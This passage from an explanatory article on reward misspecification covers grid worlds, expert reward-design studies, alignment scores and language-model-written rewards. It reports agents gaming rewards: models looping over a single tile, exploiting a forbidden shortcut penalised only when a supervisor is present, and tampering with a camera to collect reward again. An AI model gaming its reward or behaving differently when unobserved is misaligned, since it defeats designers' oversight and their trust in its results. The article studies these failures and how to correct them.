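| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In all four tasks, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and training with the penalty on visits did better. In the epidemic task, though, the penalty recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

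The guarantee does not cover situations the base policy never visits, such as the route through the gap on the wall grid if the base policy always stops at (2,3). A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the agent against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

### Recent tests with more capable agents

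In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid worlds into text and had language models act in them. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. They trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on this reward. At every size, the models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The two largest earned about 22 points of proxy reward and a true score near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

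Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the task, completed laps and earned 24 points of proxy reward. The loop therefore seems to earn about as much as the laps, and the trained models settled on it because they found it first. GPT-5-mini, which also had no training on the task, fell into the loop even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

In another task, the designer never wants the agent to use a certain shortcut, but the agent is penalised for it only when a supervisor is present. In two of three runs, the model with 7 billion parameters reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true score of about 10. The model with 14 billion reached a proxy reward of about 40 and a true score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at the larger size, but with these rounded figures it is 15 for both models. The larger model exploited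 the shortcut and still had a higher true score than the smaller one.

Results outside navigation are also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but every model had one. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, models exploited their reward only above a certain size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models and found substantially more exploits in the one with additional reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that "more capable" covers two abilities. A model that understands the task better may guess what the designer meant, while one that optimises harder is more likely to find flaws in the reward.

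Limiting how far ahead an agent plans can prevent some exploits. In a grid world from *MONA* (2025), an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can block the camera with one box and collect the reward more than once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that an agent planning over the full episode tampered with the camera in 91.5% of cases. An agent that planned only a short way ahead, and used a separate approval signal to account for long-term effects, never tampered with it.

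A short horizon doesn't remove every loop. On the wall grid with one-sided progress, shuttling still has a higher discounted return than the eight-move route when γ is 0.5 (1.33 versus 1.25).

### When a stronger optimiser helps

Suppose an agent on the wall grid compares every plan of N moves and carries out the one with the highest discounted return. The table gives the result when γ = 0.9 and the agent receives 1 for arriving plus either signed or one-sided progress. The true return is in brackets.

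| Moves planned | Signed progress | One-sided progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stays at the wall (0) | Shuttles at the start (0) |
| 8 | Arrives on move 8 (0.478) | Arrives on move 8 (0.478) |
| 20 | Arrives on move 8 (0.478) | Arrives on move 20 (0.135) |
| 100 | Arrives on move 8 (0.478) | Arrives on move 100 (0.00003) |

Planning eight moves ahead instead of four helps under both rewards, because it gets the agent past the wall. Planning more than eight moves ahead changes nothing under signed progress, but under one-sided progress the agent goes round the wall, steps back and forth beside the target to collect more bonuses, and enters the target on the last possible move.

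In some experiments, stronger agents did better on the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, small models walked into the water, which ended the episode and its step penalties. One run with the largest model instead reached the goal with a nearly perfect score, but other runs did not.

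A weak learner can therefore hide a fault in the reward. The LCLA robot described earlier drove to its target even though the reward printed in its paper favours stopping 1.6 m away. Retraining it with the same formula, a higher discount factor and more exploration might teach it to stay at that distance.

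## How can a designer find and correct a wrong reward?

Most designers look for faults by trial and error. They write the reward as a weighted sum of terms, such as progress, clearance and a collision penalty. Then they train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and change a weight or add a term. When Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

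This catches faults that are easy to see, such as a robot driving in circles. But every change needs another training run, and each run uses only one algorithm, one group of settings and usually a few maps. A reward that works in those runs may still fail with other algorithms, settings or maps.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues measured how well a reward that works for one learner works for another. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It counts as hungry unless it has just eaten, and the true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, when it isn't hungry. The designer's reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

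They tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by how much true reward the agents collected during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's rank correlation between the old and new rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings, about 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means reversed ones.

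One of the rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further trials, agents with γ = 0.8 avoided hunger for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps, while those with γ = 0.99 avoided it for only about 13,000.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards that experts had written, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

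These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. An average over ten agents is noisy, and noise pushes a rank correlation toward zero. Changing γ can also change which behaviour is best, as it did for signed progress on the wall grid, so some of the disagreement comes from the task rather than from learning. But the further trials confirm that some rewards work well with one learner and badly with another.

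This makes it risky to copy a reward from a published project. It also weakens comparisons between algorithms, because researchers who tune a reward with their own algorithm and then use it to test a rival give their own algorithm an advantage.

### What thirty experts submitted

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent for the same task. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best. Every available algorithm could learn from the true reward, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

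In 16 of the 30 submissions, the best behaviour under the submitted reward was wrong in at least some layouts. Here are two of those submitted rewards beside the true reward.

| State | True reward | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under participant 25's reward, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever. Participant 23's reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the agent again does best by staying at the water, where it collects a reward of 0.5 on most steps. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty.

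This is the same fault as a bonus for hovering beside a target. It comes from ranking the states from best to worst and giving each a number to match, a natural approach that 83% of the participants described aloud. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Participant 23, who was one of them, even warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, but submitted a reward that contained one.

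Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded reward kept a standard agent from hunger for 138,092 training steps, compared with 1,031 for the submitted reward. The test did not use the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen, so it shows that the final rewards transferred badly, but not that they were poor choices for the participants' own agents.

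### Checks that need no retraining

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn. For a robot heading to a target, the first definition might count arrivals and collisions. The training program logs these counts but never trains on them, so the designer can see if arrivals fall while the training reward rises. The log can still mislead the designer if its measurements are wrong, as happened with the hallucinated Oracle.

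When the log shows that an agent isn't reaching the target, the designer needs to know whether the agent is stuck or the reward is wrong. One way to find out is to add up the training reward along a path known to be good and compare it with the agent's own total.

On the wall grid with signed progress and γ = 0.9, the eight-move route has a return of 2.75 and standing at the wall has a return of 1. An agent that stays at the wall is therefore stuck on the worse option, and better exploration could help. With one-sided progress, shuttling back and forth has a higher return than the route, so the designer has to change the reward.

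### Comparing two rankings

The same idea works with several paths. A person ranks them from best to worst, a program ranks them by their return under the proposed reward, and the designer looks for disagreements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

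P is the number of pairs of paths that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a person ranks four ways of behaving on the wall grid. The last two columns give the returns with γ = 0.9, including the reward of 1 for arriving.

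| Behaviour | Person's rank | One-sided progress | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-move route | 1 | 4.46 | 4.478 |
| One step out and back, then the same route | 2 | 4.62 | 4.387 |
| Shuttling forever | Joint 3 | 5.26 | 4.00 |
| Standing at the wall forever | Joint 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

One-sided progress orders two pairs the same way as the person, both of which compare an arriving path with standing at the wall. It reverses three pairs and does not tie the one pair that the person ties, so its score is (2 − 3)/√(5 × 6), or about −0.18. Potential-based shaping orders all five untied pairs as the person does and has the same tie, so it scores 1.

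Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping never changes the score if the two paths in each pair start from the same place (or from the same mix of places), but it can if they don't. For example, stepping into the target from (5,2) has a true return of 1, while the eight-move route has a true return of 0.478. Shaping raises these returns to 2 and 4.478, reversing their order, because the longer route starts at a lower potential.

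The score depends on which paths the person sees. If the person had ranked only the eight-move route and standing at the wall, the one-sided progress reward would have scored a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied paths, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their tests, scores from 12 such paths correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

A score can also be high despite a serious disagreement. In one of their examples, a car earns 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, and the score is 0.67. The formula gives this pair no more weight than the obvious preference for a completed trip over a crash, so the designer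 should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, using the food-and-water grid. Participants repeatedly chose between two rewards after seeing an expert's ranking of 12 paths. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised this only to 95%.

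However, the "expert" ranking came from the true reward, so the score gave participants an unusually good hint. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to make.

A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder design problem. Eleven practitioners were asked to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants could see the return of each path under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score.

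Agents trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of tests for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The standard error for the five people without the score was also 20 percentage points. Five values between 0% and 100% can have that average and error only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, so one more working reward would have doubled the group's average.

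Participants with the score still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times for those without it, but they reported a lower mental workload.

### Learning the correction from preferences

A program can also adjust the reward. Muslimani and colleagues made a smooth version of the score and had a program choose the weights that maximised it. In the landing task, agents trained with rewards learned from all 148 judgements succeeded in 70% of tests, about as often as agents trained with rewards from people who had seen the score. Agents trained with the simulator's own reward succeeded every time.

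They also learned the weight of a progress term in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, from 1,429 pairs of drives in which the faster lap counted as better. The program raised the weight from 1 to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. When the judgements favoured timid driving, the program raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4, and the cars collided less often.

The smooth score has little slope where the reward strongly contradicts a judgement, so such pairs have little effect on the weights during training. This prevents a few mistaken judgements from distorting the weights. But if only one or two pairs in the data show a dangerous shortcut, they might have little effect too.

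*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains an agent on the current reward, and a person compares the agent's paths with those of a safe reference policy. It then fits the correction to the person's preferences and trains the agent again. Where the original reward ranks two paths the same way the person does, the method keeps the correction near zero. Where the rankings differ, it tends to lower the reward of the rejected path rather than raise that of the preferred one.

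On the wall grid with one-sided progress, for example, the agent shuttles between (1,3) and (2,3), but the person prefers the eight-move route. Both paths use the move from (1,3) to (2,3), so the correction should fall mainly on the move back. If the correction is −1, fifteen moves of shuttling earn 1 point instead of 8, while the route still earns 7. The retrained agent might then shuttle beside the target, unless the learned correction also covers retreats there. If it does shuttle there, the person would have to compare paths again.

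On Pan and colleagues' tests of reward hacking, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The preferences came from a formula rather than people, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people overlook a fault.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer can check a reward only in situations they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it based on the environments the designer had in mind.

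They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward. Two possible true rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training remain about equally likely, unless the robot had a prior reason to favour one.

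A designer who tests only on open grids will see the same behaviour with Manhattan distance as with shortest-path distance. If the designer chose Manhattan distance and the robot later meets a wall, the formula is no evidence that the designer wanted the distance to ignore walls.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer trains a robot to cross dirt and avoid grass on the way to a target, but forgets that there might be lava. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, a straight route takes four moves and crosses two cells of lava, and a detour takes eight moves. Since the training map had no lava, the robot can't tell whether entering a lava cell adds 5, 0 or −5 to the reward.

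| Extra value of a lava cell | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

If the robot maximises average reward over the possible reward functions, it drives over the lava, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. Uncertainty about the reward changes the route only if the robot also plans cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

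In simulations, this cautious robot entered lava less often than a literal robot that followed the written reward, even when its input was only 50 numbers per cell and nothing labelled the lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot had to make a harder inference, because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

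In another test, two sensors had always agreed during training, but when they encountered lava, one reported a target and the other did not. The robot could not tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors reported.

The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method also has to work out what behaviour many different rewards would produce, which takes a lot of computation outside small grids. It can consider only rewards built from the features it has, so if shortest-path distance isn't one of them, the robot can't infer that the designer wanted to use it.

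### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do most of the trial and error. In the usual loop, a model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each. The system picks the best agent and sends the results back to the model, which revises the reward.

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published a benchmark of such systems, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. They compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, though they tested one method on only 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, and the other trained four.

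It helps to try many rewards because their results can vary widely. In one round, the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and all of them ran without errors. The resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

One method, REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards, was strongest overall, and none of the others was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also switched 30 design choices on or off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

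- keeping the version of the agent that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback before sending it to the model
- ranking rewards by how often the agent completes the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

The researchers tested 30 choices, so one of these four results could be due to chance. Many choices that sound sensible had no clear effect, including giving the model tips on reward design. The researchers then started from an existing method, tried 24 configurations, and arrived at a simple recipe. One version of it ranked first overall, and the other, whose search did not use the benchmark's scores, ranked second.

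Later rounds helped less, probably because the model mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed a reward's structure. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's hand-written *reference rewards*. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance to the reference reward, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. A reward can therefore produce a better agent without resembling the one a person wrote, so it is hard to judge a reward by reading its code.

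A check before training can be too easy to pass. For a time, the researchers tested whether each new reward gave a higher score to a skilled demonstration than to random movement. This test rejected none of about 600 rewards. One-sided progress on the wall grid would also pass such a test, because its fault shows only when the comparison includes an agent that exploits it.

### High scores for strange behaviour

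Two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent completed its task and whether it moved naturally. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally, and some flailed wildly.

The researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned similar scores, so the fault was in the reference reward and not only in the search methods. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips, good and bad, 70 were the lowest possible, so the nine agents do not show that high scores made the movement worse.

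In a more worrying case, a simulated assistance robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The reference reward combines distance to the target with other terms, including contact force. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a brief but harmful push may have changed the total reward very little.

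This human study is small, and both raters were among the benchmark's authors. Their ratings correlated at only 0.54 for naturalness, compared with 0.83 for completion, so the study can't reliably estimate how often agents behave badly. But a single clip is enough to show that a high-scoring agent can injure someone, and a small panel can tell that an agent is hopping backwards instead of walking.

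A language model can search through more rewards than a person could, but the search still needs a score, and any fault in that score affects every reward it selects. Some systems replace the score with a model that evaluates videos. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that was told to trot but might instead pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs dragged. A video shows this difference, which a reward for forward motion doesn't measure. The system stores every reward with a description of the resulting movement, so the model can return to an earlier attempt. People preferred its results in 51% to 63% of pairwise comparisons.

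Judging agents from video can also be unreliable. In the Anthropic and Edinburgh study, human ratings of completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the assistance tasks. The model that judged videos was least accurate on the agents with the highest scores, where its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had also rated clips that didn't show the outcome, which people discovered only by watching them. For the robot scratching an arm, a judge would need the force readings as well as the video.
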